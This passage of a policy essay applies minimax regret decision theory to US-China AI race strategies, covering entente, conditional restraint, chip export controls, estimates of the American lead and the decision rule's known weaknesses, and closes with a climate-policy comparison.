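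The choice of model changes the threshold for racing when monitoring fails completely. The government then holds back alone, and in RAND's model it still bears the full c. Its regret under unconditional restraint is 0.24, so racing is the choice whenever c is below 0.24, which corresponds to a risk of about 9.2%. In Roussel and colleagues' model the threshold is 7.0%, because holding back alone removes some of the danger. At the baseline risk, restraint still has lower regret than racing in both models, but the margin is smaller in RAND's (0.24 against 0.39) than in Roussel and colleagues' (0.114 against 0.39).

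Abraham and colleagues define c broadly to include loss of control, instability between great powers and the misuse of AI to make weapons, so a government could consider loss of control very unlikely and still put c above 0.08. They also acknowledge that their model leaves out any advantage in coming second, such as learning from the leader's work. If that advantage made second place as good as first, a head start would be worth nothing, and minimax regret would not select racing at any positive c.

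## Adding entente to the table

Under entente, a coalition of allies builds a lead over the rival and uses part of that lead to work on safety. The earlier tables omit this strategy because the two sides in them are equal. Roussel and colleagues also omit it, since a country in their model can only race or pause. They suggest adding a third option, in which a country keeps developing AI but with more attention to safety. They expect this option to be rational only in a "Goldilocks zone" of very specific circumstances. The new calculations below use illustrative numbers to give some idea of where that zone might be.

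### The entente row

The row depends on these assumptions:

- The coalition wins the race 70% of the time. This is its chance after it has spent part of its lead on safety.
- If it wins, it loses control of its AI with probability kr. At k = 1 the lead has bought no safety, and at k = 0.5 it has halved the risk.
- A rival that wins loses control with probability r, as before.
- Confronting the rival costs 0.05, whoever wins.
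- Every type of rival races in reply.

A win is then worth 1 − 3kr on average, and a defeat is worth 0.2 − 2.2r. The payoff is:

0.7 × (1 − 3kr) + 0.3 × (0.2 − 2.2r) − 0.05 = 0.71 − 2.1kr − 0.66r

Entente's payoff is the same in every column because every rival responds to it in the same way. At r = 15%, the payoff is 0.296 if k is 1 and 0.4535 if k is 0.5. Both are higher than 0.21, previously the best payoff against a determined racer, so adding the entente row raises the regret of the other strategies in that column.

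| Strategy | Maximum regret without entente | With entente, k = 1 | With entente, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Unconditional restraint | 0.484 | 0.484 | 0.484 |
| Conditional restraint | 0.068 | 0.154 | 0.3115 |
| Entente | – | 0.304 | 0.1465 |

If the lead does not reduce the risk, minimax regret still selects conditional restraint, although its maximum regret has more than doubled. If the lead halves the risk, the rule selects entente. In that case, a government that chose conditional restraint and met a determined racer would get 0.142 when it could have had 0.4535.

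Entente dominates racing in both cases. Even at k = 1, raising the chance of winning from 50% to 70% adds 0.2 × 0.68 = 0.136 to the expected payoff, well above the 0.05 that confrontation subtracts. A government that can assemble an entente therefore has no reason to race alone. Maximin selects entente in both cases, as it selected racing before, because the other strategies all get their worst payoffs against the determined racer.

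Someone who assigns probabilities to the kinds of rival would prefer entente to conditional restraint if the probability of a determined racer were above 29% (k = 0.5) or 65% (k = 1). The threshold for preferring racing alone to conditional restraint was 84%.

### How much safety the lead has to buy

Entente has its largest regret against a cooperative rival, where it gives up the 0.60 that mutual restraint would have paid. Conditional restraint has its largest regret against a determined racer, where it gets 0.142. Entente therefore has the smaller maximum regret when its payoff is above the midpoint of these two figures:

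(0.60 + 0.142) / 2 = 0.371

At r = 15%, the entente payoff is 0.611 − 0.315k, which is above 0.371 when k is below 0.76, so the coalition has to cut its own risk by about 24%. For other values of r, k has to be below (0.15 + 0.60r) / 2.1r.

| Loss-of-control risk | Cut in risk that entente needs |
|---|---|
| 5% | None, and its risk could even be 71% higher |
| 10% | None |
| 12% | 12% |
| 15% | 24% |
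| 20% | 36% |

People who think AI is fairly safe can therefore favour entente without believing that anyone will use the lead to work on safety, but those who put the risk at 15% or more need some reason to believe this will happen.

At k = 0.5, a confrontation cost above 0.13 also reverses the choice, making conditional restraint better. If a war would be as bad as losing control, a cost of 0.05 corresponds to about a 2% chance of war, and a cost of 0.13 to about 5%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says it is hard to imagine either the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival to stop apparently harmless activity. But it considers an attack more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, which is roughly how a successful coalition would look to Beijing. It also warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to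 end in war.

A rival that falls behind might also take more risks. Despite its title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* offers only weak evidence of this. If entente raised the rival's own risk above 27.5% and changed nothing else, conditional restraint would again have the smaller maximum regret at k = 0.5.

### What safety costs in speed

Both cases above give the coalition a 70% chance of winning, but a coalition has to slow down to halve its risk. In the earlier tables, a racer beats a restrained rival by odds of 4 to 1. In Roussel and colleagues' formula, each equal cut in risk divides the odds of winning by the same factor. If we extend the formula to a half-measure, a coalition that halves its risk also halves its odds.

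A coalition with a 70% chance of winning at full speed has odds of 7 to 3. Halving the risk reduces those odds to 7 to 6, or a 54% chance. Entente is then worth only 0.307, hardly more than the 0.296 it would be worth with no spending on safety, and conditional restraint is the minimax regret choice. To have a 70% chance after halving the risk, the coalition would need an 82% chance at full speed.

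The same formula gives three ranges:

| Coalition's chance of winning at full speed | Minimax regret choice |
|---|---|
| Below about 76% | Conditional restraint, even if the coalition halves its risk |
| About 76% to 81% | Entente, but only if the coalition halves its risk |
| Above about 81% | Entente, even if the coalition buys no safety |

So halving the risk is decisive only in a narrow zone. The zone would be wider if safety work slowed the coalition less, for example because AI systems did much of the research. But a defender of entente can't assume both a long lead and a large cut in risk, because the coalition has to give up some of one to get more of the other.

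Finishing first may not end the danger either. Roussel and colleagues end the game when one side builds superintelligence, but acknowledge that the loser might still build its own. A coalition that won safely would then need a way to stop or persuade the rival it had just beaten.

### Holding the coalition in reserve

A government could also combine conditional restraint with entente. It would hold back under a verified agreement while its allies stayed ready to build a lead together. If it caught the rival racing, it would switch to entente.

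Keeping the coalition ready costs something, here 0.02. With another 0.02 for monitoring, the payoff against a cooperative or opportunistic rival is 0.56. Against a determined racer the agreement collapses at once, so neither cost applies. The coalition starts late, however, and its chance of winning falls from 70% to 60%:

0.6 × (1 − 3kr) + 0.4 × (0.2 − 2.2r) − 0.05

At r = 15%, this is 0.363 if k is 0.5 and 0.228 if k is 1. The table compares the maximum regrets.

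| Strategy | k = 0.5 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional restraint with the coalition as fallback | 0.0905 | 0.068 |
| Plain conditional restraint | 0.3115 | 0.154 |
| Entente | 0.1465 | 0.304 |
| Fallback, if readiness makes every rival race | 0.237 | 0.372 |

The fallback has the smallest maximum regret in both cases, so a government could choose it without settling how much a lead would improve safety. It does 0.02 worse than plain conditional restraint when the agreement holds and much better when the agreement fails.

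Entente might also make failure less likely. A cheater that is caught keeps its head start and wins 60% of the time under plain conditional restraint, but it would win only 40% of the time against the coalition. The opportunist from the earlier tables puts the risk at 5%. If it expects the coalition to run the same risk, its payoff from detected cheating falls from 0.546 to 0.394, and the chance of detection needed to deter it falls from 69% to 37%.

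The effect on determined racers is larger still. A rival certain of being caught would get 0.52 − 2.52r by cheating. Whatever it believes about the risk, that is less than the 0.60 it would get by keeping the agreement. In the earlier section, determined racers raced because they expected to keep their head start, and the coalition takes that away. Fewer governments would fit the determined-racer column, but it still belongs in the table because a rival might doubt that the allies would act together, or might race for reasons outside the model.

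All of this fails if the rival mistakes a coalition held in reserve for one about to race. The last row of the table shows the result if every rival makes that mistake. The government then gets only the late-start payoff, even against a rival that would have cooperated, and minimax regret selects entente at k = 0.5 and plain conditional restraint at k = 1. If the fallback only might provoke a cooperative rival, minimax regret still selects it until the chance of doing so passes about 54% at k = 0.5, or about 34% at k = 1.

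Chip controls are the hardest part of this strategy to design. If the allies lifted them to reassure China, a later coalition might have less than a 60% chance of winning. Keeping them would preserve the lead, but Chinese officials would have some reason to doubt that the restraint was mutual.

### The size of the American lead

Most published measurements of the lead are close to Sacks's estimate of six to nine months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one capability index. On that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months, according to CFR, the think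 tank Goldstein writes for.

It is less clear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported in September that China was closing it. A month later, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3%, the lowest on record. Such a percentage is hard to compare with a lead in months, because a small difference in score can take a long time to close when the remaining problems are the hardest.

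The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has found a similar trend for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The Decoder reports that the institute put them four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. Epoch AI gives an average of four months since January 2026. These figures don't directly measure the gap between China and the United States. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but some Chinese developers now keep their best models closed.

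The lead looks larger on some dangerous abilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. In another test with 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. Still, Kimi K3 completed the network attack in one of its ten attempts, so the difference was partly in reliability.

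CFR suggests that the overall gap may be widening because American companies use AI to speed up the development of their next models. Anthropic similarly argues that companies with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms, so a lead in hardware also produces a lead in methods. On this view, the lead in months understates the American advantage. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

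The measured lead is well short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes the allies can secure, and nobody has a reliable way to turn months into a probability of winning. A seven-month lead might be decisive if AI were improving itself very quickly, but worth little if progress were slow and China could copy what it saw. Roussel and colleagues conjecture that more uncertainty about the size of the gap would make a mutual pause easier to sustain.

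### The November rule on overseas chips

In May 2026 Anthropic identified two main ways Chinese labs had kept up despite American controls. One was access to restricted chips, through smuggling or data centres outside China. American law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use, so Alibaba and ByteDance could reportedly train their leading models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. The other was distillation, or training on the outputs of American models.

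A November 2026 Commerce Department rule restricts the use of overseas data centres. At about the same time, OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences against distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the two measures together as a threat to methods Chinese developers have long relied on. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that the measures are already delaying major models, including Z.AI's GLM-5.5.

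The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, gives the most specific forecast. Moonshot usually puts out a major release every six months, and expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. If each release brought no more progress than before, Moonshot would progress at half its present speed. After a year it would be about six months further behind, and an average gap of seven months would have grown to 13, just inside Anthropic's target range.

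That is close to the best case for the rule. It assumes a complete cut-off, and a company that released models less often might improve each one more. Companies that want the restrictions relaxed also have a reason to describe them as harmful, although Moonshot's shareholders would not like to hear it.

Distillation could offset much of the effect. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that wider use of distillation could undercut the chip controls, since developers can build on their American rivals' abilities. The US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic, and according to The Decoder, Kimi K3's weak results on cyber tests fit the accusation. Anthropic replies that distillation itself requires a lot of computing power, so tighter chip controls would limit it too. The rule is only weeks old, and it isn't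 yet clear from delayed releases how far it has changed the gap.

### Whether anyone has spent a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner's plan is to use part of a lead to improve safety, for instance by doing extra alignment work while AI is improving fastest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that this assumes the American government would treat safety as an important goal, and adds that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

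Companies have given up some speed. In April 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners, who used it to find and fix weaknesses in their software. The makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic presumably gave up sales by limiting the release, and a company with a close competitor might have been less willing. OpenAI's pause in September is closer to what entente requires, because OpenAI stopped work on the most capable models themselves.

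Neither case shows that a lead reduces the risk of losing control by 24%. Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview because of what people might do with the model, and there is no indication that it slowed its work on the next one. OpenAI paused in reaction to one failure rather than as a planned use of a lead.

Anthropic also compares safety practices in the two countries. In 2025 only three of the 13 leading Chinese labs published any safety test results. CAISI found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. These figures suggest the leaders are currently more careful than the followers. But they mostly concern misuse, and a model that refuses to help a criminal may still pursue goals of its own. American labs might also be just as careful without a lead, because of pressure from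 customers, the risk of lawsuits or the beliefs of their staff.

Money and time can also go to the wrong precautions. Amodei writes that when a company commits to a fixed list of safety requirements, the ones that matter little are very likely to take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. He says Anthropic has seen this several times in its own voluntary policies. He uses the point to argue for flexible rules, but it also means a coalition could spend months of its lead on precautions and leave k close to 1.

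Fudenberg and Koh's model gives a rough idea of what the coalition could gain by using its lead well. Suppose safety research moves half as fast as AI does at full speed. A year of racing then puts AI six months ahead of safety research, and a seven-month pause lets safety research make up three and a half of those months. That is a substantial improvement, but the pause uses up an average American lead, and nobody knows how much of the danger would remain.

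### Whether chip controls help or harm cooperation

The entente row assumes every rival races in reply, so it excludes any benefit to the coalition from a later agreement. Supporters of the strategy would dispute that assumption. Anthropic expects safety talks to go best from a large lead, and thinks such a lead would also give Washington leverage over how countries govern AI.

The table can include the possibility that a coalition that gained a lead could sometimes trade it for a verified agreement with a cooperative or opportunistic rival. The agreement would be worth 0.53, which is the usual 0.58 minus a 0.05 penalty for confrontation. At k = 1, entente would have a smaller maximum regret than plain conditional restraint if the coalition reached such an agreement at least 64% of the time. That is a high rate, but a government confident of its bargaining power could prefer entente even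 if the lead did not directly improve safety.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* expects racing to make cooperation harder. It quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that American-linked actors have almost entirely constructed the idea that China is racing to superintelligence. It argues that Washington hasn't consistently been racing either, citing repeated loosening of the chip controls, including conditional permission to ship Nvidia's H200 chips to China. By the same reasoning, Chinese officials could take the November rule as a sign that Washington has started racing.

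*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an article in the ChinAI newsletter, criticises the case for tighter controls more broadly, accusing Anthropic of unfounded confidence and an unwillingness to consider contrary evidence. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in restricting Chinese labs, since it competes with them. Anthropic's argument may still be right, but there is much less evidence that a lead helps diplomacy than that Chinese labs are short of chips.

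Events in November 2026 don't settle whether pressure made China more or less willing to hold back. The new controls didn't stop Trump and Xi from discussing AI in Shenzhen the same week. But talking commits a government to little, and neither government has publicly accepted a limit on its most advanced AI that would settle the question.

Some cooperation might continue even under entente. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so a coalition would have good reason to share what it learned about alignment. If its work also halved the rival's risk, the payoff from entente would rise by about 0.05, enough to offset the assumed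 loss from confrontation. The coalition would need to be careful about what it shared, because some methods that make AI easier to control also make it more useful, and could help the rival catch up.

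## Checking whether a regret table can be trusted

Adding entente to the table raised the maximum regret of conditional restraint from 0.068 to 0.154, even when the allies' lead did not improve safety and nothing about conditional restraint itself had changed. Regret is measured against the best strategy on the list, so an analyst can change which strategy has the lowest maximum regret by adding or removing others. The choice of rivals and the payoff scale can change the result in similar ways. The cases below are new calculations using Roussel and colleagues' formula, with the same illustrative numbers as before.

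### An extra option that nobody would choose

Suppose r is 4%, a little above the switching point of 3.0%. With three strategies in the table, conditional restraint has a maximum regret of 0.077 and racing has 0.104, so the rule selects conditional restraint.

We can now add a strategy of sabotaging the rival's AI programme from the start. We assume its payoff is 0.556 against a determined racer, because it slows down a rival that would have raced anyway, but only 0.1 against the other two types, because it starts a conflict with a government that would have kept an agreement.

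| Strategy | Cooperative rival | Opportunistic rival | Determined racer | Maximum regret without sabotage | With sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0.496 | 0.496 | 0.496 | 0.104 | 0.104 |
| Unconditional restraint | 0.60 | 0.290 | 0.290 | 0.290 | 0.290 |
| Conditional restraint | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.419 | 0.077 | 0.137 |
| Sabotage | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.556 | – | 0.50 |

Sabotage has by far the largest maximum regret, so the rule would not select it. But including it in the table raises the best payoff against a determined racer by 0.06, which adds 0.06 to the regret of every other strategy in that column. Conditional restraint has its largest regret there, which rises to 0.137. Racing's largest regret is against the cooperative rival and stays at 0.104, so the rule now selects racing.

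Any payoff from 0.53 to 0.99 for sabotage against a determined racer would have the same effect. At the baseline risk of 15%, the choice is harder to overturn, because sabotage would need to have a payoff above 0.53 against a rival where racing yields only 0.21.

Sabotage is a serious proposal. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for dominance in AI. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), written for RAND, models the United States and China in a series of games. In the simplest, a single-round prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry less stable.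 Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

With payoffs like those in Root's first game, sabotage would be the best strategy in every column, and the rule would choose it. Sabotage is a poor choice in the table above because two of the three rivals would have kept an agreement.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, takes the opposite view of sabotage, arguing that the basic threat behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction isn't credible. If so, the row describes something governments can't do, and an analyst should delete it. At r = 4%, the choice between racing and restraint therefore depends on whether a third strategy is feasible, even though neither side would recommend that strategy.

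### Chernoff's objection and the replies to it

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret on these grounds in the 1950s. His objection rests on the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the principle that a new option may itself be chosen but should not change which of the old options is best. Savage illustrated the objection with a customer who is about to buy a chicken, hears that the butcher also has geese, and asks for a duck.

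TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) call the principle "row adjunction" and list Savage's rule as violating it. Adding sabotage to the table causes a violation, but adding entente when it halved the risk did not, because the rule then chose entente itself. At r = 4%, conditional restraint has a smaller maximum regret than racing when those are the only two options (0.077 against 0.084), and it also beats unconditional restraint and sabotage in two-way comparisons. Yet racing has the smallest maximum regret when all four are in the table.

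Savage agreed that the rule does not identify the best act, but replied that nobody had said it did. He saw it as a rule of thumb for cases where "best" has no practical meaning. Someone who could rank all acts consistently, without violating dominance, would in effect already have personal probabilities and could use those instead.

He also thought the behaviour was natural in a group. A banquet committee about to agree on chicken might well compromise on duck after learning that goose was available. In a cabinet at r = 4%, a minister certain that the rival is a determined racer gives up 0.077 by accepting conditional restraint. Once sabotage is possible, the same minister gives up 0.137 by accepting conditional restraint but only 0.06 by accepting racing. A colleague who trusts the rival gives up 0.104 by accepting racing, so racing becomes the compromise with the smallest maximum sacrifice.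 This is a believable account of how cabinets work, but it also means that a minister can pull the others towards racing by proposing a more extreme option.

Another reply treats the violation as a sign that the chooser doesn't know the odds. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, proposes identifying ambiguity by this kind of behaviour. On that view, a chooser whose preference shifts when an option is added lacks a firm probability for the rival's type.

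Defenders can also point out that other rules have faults. Maximin satisfies row adjunction but violates what TU Delft call "bonus invariance", the principle that adding the same amount to every payoff in a column should change nothing. Suppose an ally promises the government compensation worth 0.1 if the rival proves to be a determined racer, whatever the government does. At the baseline, the worst payoff of conditional restraint rises from 0.142 to 0.242, while the worst payoff of racing is still 0.21, against the other rivals. The maximin choice therefore switches from racing to conditional restraint, though the promise gives no reason to prefer either and leaves the regrets unchanged.

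The mathematician John Milnor began the study of such principles at RAND with *Games Against Nature* (1951). Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves that no rule can satisfy all five of these:

- Adding an option doesn't change how two existing options compare.
- Two options are equally good if one becomes the other when two states swap payoffs, provided the chooser considers neither state more likely.
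- Splitting a state into two identical states changes nothing.
- An option that is at least as good in every state, and better in one, is better overall.
- If X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.

The proof needs only three options:

| Option | State 1 | State 2a | State 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 1 |

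If 2a and 2b were a single state, X and Y would be mirror images and so equally good. Splitting the state can't change that. Y and Z are also mirror images, since swapping the payoffs in states 1 and 2b turns one into the other. So X and Z must be equally good, but Z is never worse than X and is better in state 2a.

Minimax regret gives all three options a maximum regret of 1, so it fails the fourth principle as well as the first. An analyst can make the rule satisfy the fourth principle by deleting dominated options before applying it, as Savage recommended, but there is no fix that simple for the first. A critic who rejects the rule for failing the first principle should say which of the other principles a replacement would give up.

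The strategy that minimax regret selects can depend on which losing strategies are in the table, but a government can limit this problem. Decision theory, as Manski describes it, takes the set of choices as fixed in advance. An analyst can therefore list the strategies before working out any payoffs, and include only those that the government could carry out. Deleting each losing row in turn then shows whether the choice depends on one of them.

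### An extra rival that is very unlikely

Columns can have an even larger effect. Take the original three strategies and add a rival that drops out if the government races and holds back otherwise. Racing against it brings a certain win, which is worth (1 − r) − 2r = 1 − 3r. Conditional restraint pays 0.58, so its regret in the new column is 0.42 − 3r. Racing still has its largest regret, 2.6r, against the ordinary cooperative rival. The two are equal when:

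0.42 − 3r = 2.6r, so r = 0.42 / 5.6 = 7.5%

One rival has raised the switching point from 3.0% to 7.5%, and minimax regret ignores how likely that rival is. At r = 5%, it selects racing even if officials think the chance of meeting such a rival is one in a thousand. With the other three types equally likely, expected value would favour racing over conditional restraint only if that chance were above 15%.

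A supporter of racing could honestly add this column, arguing that nobody can rule the rival out. An official could respond by multiplying the column's regrets by a weight below 1, as they could for a far-fetched value of r. At r = 5%, any weight below 0.48 makes conditional restraint the recommended strategy again. The official could also check whether the column matters at the risk the government believes in. At the baseline of 15% it doesn't, because racing yields only 0.55 against the new rival, less than either kind of restraint.

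Omitted columns are harder to detect. Manski describes the list of states as a list of "known unknowns", and decision theory has no method for dealing with possibilities that nobody has thought of. An analyst might also want to drop the determined racer's column on purpose, because the outcome is bad whatever the government does. Puppe and Schlag (2006) show that ignoring bad states can be consistent with Milnor's principles, but only when payoffs in those states are always lower than in all the others. This condition fails here because payoffs against a determined racer run from 0.096 to 0.21, and some payoffs against the opportunist are just as low.

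Splitting the cooperative rival into two types that behave identically is a common manipulation, but it leaves every regret unchanged. The same split can change the choice under the obvious alternative to minimax regret, which is to give all the types equal probability. Suppose the choice is between conditional restraint and an entente that halves its own risk. With three equally likely types, conditional restraint is worth 0.434 on average and entente 0.4535. After the split there are four types, and conditional restraint becomes the better choice, with an average of 0.4705. Gustafsson regards this sensitivity as a weaker objection to equal probabilities than critics suppose, since the theorem shows that any plausible rule must either share it or give up something else.

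### What the payoff scale has to mean

The baseline table contains five different payoffs: 0.096, 0.142, 0.21, 0.58 and 0.60. Replacing them with 0, 1, 6, 9 and 10 keeps their order, so maximin still selects racing. But the maximum regret is now 4 for racing and 5 for conditional restraint, so minimax regret selects racing too. The new scores would suit an official who thinks that falling from 0.21 to 0.142 is worse than missing the chance to rise from 0.21 to 0.60.

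Anyone who uses the table therefore has to defend the size of the gaps between payoffs as well as their order. C needs the most defending, because it accounts for 0.30 of racing's 0.39 regret against a cooperative rival.

Most people would find a value of C hard to interpret, so an analyst can translate it into a gamble. The government chooses between getting nothing from AI, worth 0, and a gamble that ends in either a safe win, worth 1, or loss of control, worth −C. If p is the highest probability of losing control that it would accept, then (1 − p) − pC = 0, so p = 1 / (1 + C).

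| C | Highest chance of losing control the government would accept | Switching point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 11.8% |
| 2 | 33% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 9% | 0.7% |
| 99 | 1% | 0.08% |

Under the baseline, a government would therefore accept a one-in-three chance of losing control of superintelligence to avoid getting nothing from it. Many people would find that reckless. Their view implies a higher C, which counts further against racing.

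Savage admitted that people's values are often too vague for them to write down payoffs accurately. He mentioned a solution, stressed by John von Neumann, for cases where only two results matter. The chooser scores the better result 1 and the worse one 0, so the payoff becomes the probability of the better result. An AI race has at least three results, but an analyst can merge them into two in different ways and compare the choices. The table does this at r = 15%, leaving out the cost of monitoring.

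| What the government cares about | Racing | Unconditional restraint | Conditional restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| That nobody loses control of AI | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| That it wins safely itself | 0.075 | 0.30 | 0.085 |

These are maximum regrets in units of probability. Conditional restraint has the lowest maximum regret for a government that cares only about keeping AI under control. Racing has the lowest, by a narrow margin, for a government that cares only about its own safe victory and regards a rival's safe victory as no better than catastrophe. Neither calculation uses a value of C, but someone still has to decide which one matches the government's aims.

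### Choosing by lottery

In the tables so far, a government picks one strategy. Wald's theory also allows *mixed* strategies, in which the chooser uses a random device to decide. Savage's example was a library reader who can't choose between two detective stories and flips a coin.

Suppose that at the baseline the government races with probability p and otherwise follows conditional restraint. Its expected regret is 0.39p + 0.02(1 − p) against a cooperative rival and 0.068(1 − p) against a determined racer. These are equal when p is 0.11, which lowers the maximum regret to 0.061, from 0.068 under conditional restraint alone. Mixing can lower maximum regret because the two strategies do badly against different rivals, though it can't raise expected value above that of the better strategy.

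Guggenberger and Huang (2024), in *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play*, explain the method as a game against an antagonistic nature that picks the state of the world. Choosing at random makes sense against an opponent who knows the plan and would exploit it, but a rival's type is settled before the government randomizes, and nobody chose that type to harm the government.

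A literal lottery would be hard to defend. It would give the government an 11% chance of starting a race with a rival that might have held back, in order to reduce a calculated figure by 0.007. After the draw, the government would face the full regret of whichever strategy came up. The rival might also react to the lottery, which would leave it 89% confident that the government will hold back. That is enough for a rival that puts r at 15%, which needs to be only 49% confident. A rival that puts r at 10.5% would need to be 93% confident, so it would start racing.

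A country also can't split its AI programme the way the stallholder could split the stall. Random inspection is a better use of the idea. If a thorough inspection always found hidden racing in time, inspectors could deter the opportunist in the table by visiting just over 69% of sites, chosen at random.

Mixing also makes the switching point less sharp. When r is 3.0%, racing and conditional restraint each have a maximum regret of 0.078, but a lottery that gives racing a 42% chance lowers it to 0.045. The rule's switch from one pure strategy to another at 3.0% is a sign that the decision is close.

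### Whether the rule ignores usable evidence

Critics also object that minimax regret ignores what a government knows about its rival. At r = 15%, it selects entente if the lead halves the coalition's risk and conditional restraint if the lead does not reduce that risk, however likely each kind of rival is. Under expected value, the choice depended on whether the probability of a determined racer was above 29% in the first case or 65% in the second.

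The rule can therefore go wrong in both directions. If the lead halves the risk and a determined racer is only 5% likely, choosing entente loses 0.10 in expected value. If the lead doesn't reduce the risk and a determined racer is 90% likely, choosing conditional restraint loses 0.11. Years of intelligence work on which situation the country was in wouldn't change the choice unless it ruled out a type of rival altogether.

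Savage discussed a statistical example of the same fault. Someone has to estimate a coin's chance of heads from about 100,000 tosses, and the penalty is the square of the error. The usual estimate is the share of tosses that came up heads. The minimax regret estimate is slightly closer to one half. Its expected penalty is smaller only if the true chance is within about 0.04 of one half, and then by at most 0.64%. If the true chance is 0.6, the usual estimate is better by 3.5%, and its advantage grows as the true chance moves further from one half. Most people would take the usual estimate, because they have no reason to be so sure that the coin is nearly fair. Savage considered this a valid objection and concluded that minimax regret is at best a rule of thumb.

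Some evidence does change a regret table. A monitoring result changes the payoffs by changing what the government does within a strategy, and evidence that rules out a type of rival removes a column. But evidence that makes a type unlikely without ruling it out has no effect on the table, and most intelligence about a foreign government is of this kind.

Defenders reply that a Bayesian choice, one based on prior probabilities, may also perform poorly when those probabilities are false, as Guggenberger and Huang point out. An official who puts the chance of a determined racer at 10% will choose conditional restraint even if entente would halve the risk. If the rival turns out to be a determined racer, that choice has a regret of 0.3115, whereas the largest regret from entente against any rival is 0.1465. This reply is persuasive when the 10% is a guess, but much less so when it rests on a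 long record of inspections.

Halpern and Leung (2013) take an intermediate position in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*. They start from a set of possible probability estimates and weight each by its significance. Suppose one intelligence agency puts the chance of a determined racer at 10% and another at 60%, and the lead would halve the risk. Entente does 0.083 worse than conditional restraint by the first agency's estimate and 0.136 better by the second's. With equal weights, entente has the smaller maximum weighted regret. If the second agency has a poor record and its weight falls below 0.61 times the first's, conditional restraint does.

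Savage thought that people in practice combine personal judgement with the minimax rule. He described a maker of paper napkins who must decide how carefully to check their quality but doesn't know how customers will react to poor ones. Applying the rule strictly to both uncertainties would drive him out of business. Savage expected him to rely on personal judgement about the public and keep the minimax rule for the state of the product. The regret table similarly uses probabilities inside each cell but none for the rival's type.

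### A climate study with 100 states of the world

Climate economists have produced a much larger table of this kind. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, built 100 models from the published literature by combining different assumptions about population and growth, the climate, the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming. They found the best emissions policy for each model, then tested all 100 policies in all 100 models. They averaged within each cell over quantities for which they had credible probabilities, and kept the disagreements between models as separate columns.

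This design largely protects the table from Chernoff's objection. Each column already contains the policy that does best in that model, so adding another emissions path can't raise the best payoff there and change the regrets. A different kind of policy, such as reflecting sunlight away from the earth, could still raise it. An analyst of AI strategy can do the same by including the best known reply to each rival.

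The minimax regret policy cuts net emissions to zero by 2050, whereas about 80% of the candidates take longer. Averaged across the models, it limits warming to 2.2°C. Rennels and colleagues then report several things that help a reader judge this result:

- **The result under other rules.** Minimising average regret gives almost the same path until 2050. A policy that maximises expected welfare with equal probabilities reaches zero nearly thirty years later.
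- **The size of mistakes in each direction.** Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes roughly four times as much regret on average as emitting the same amount too little, and about fifteen times as much at the maximum.
- **The assumptions responsible.** The largest regrets come from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth, especially when emissions are also high.

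A sceptic can see from the last item exactly what to dispute. Someone who thinks warming does not permanently slow growth has good reason to doubt the recommendation, just as someone who can rule out a cooperative rival has reason to doubt the case for conditional restraint.

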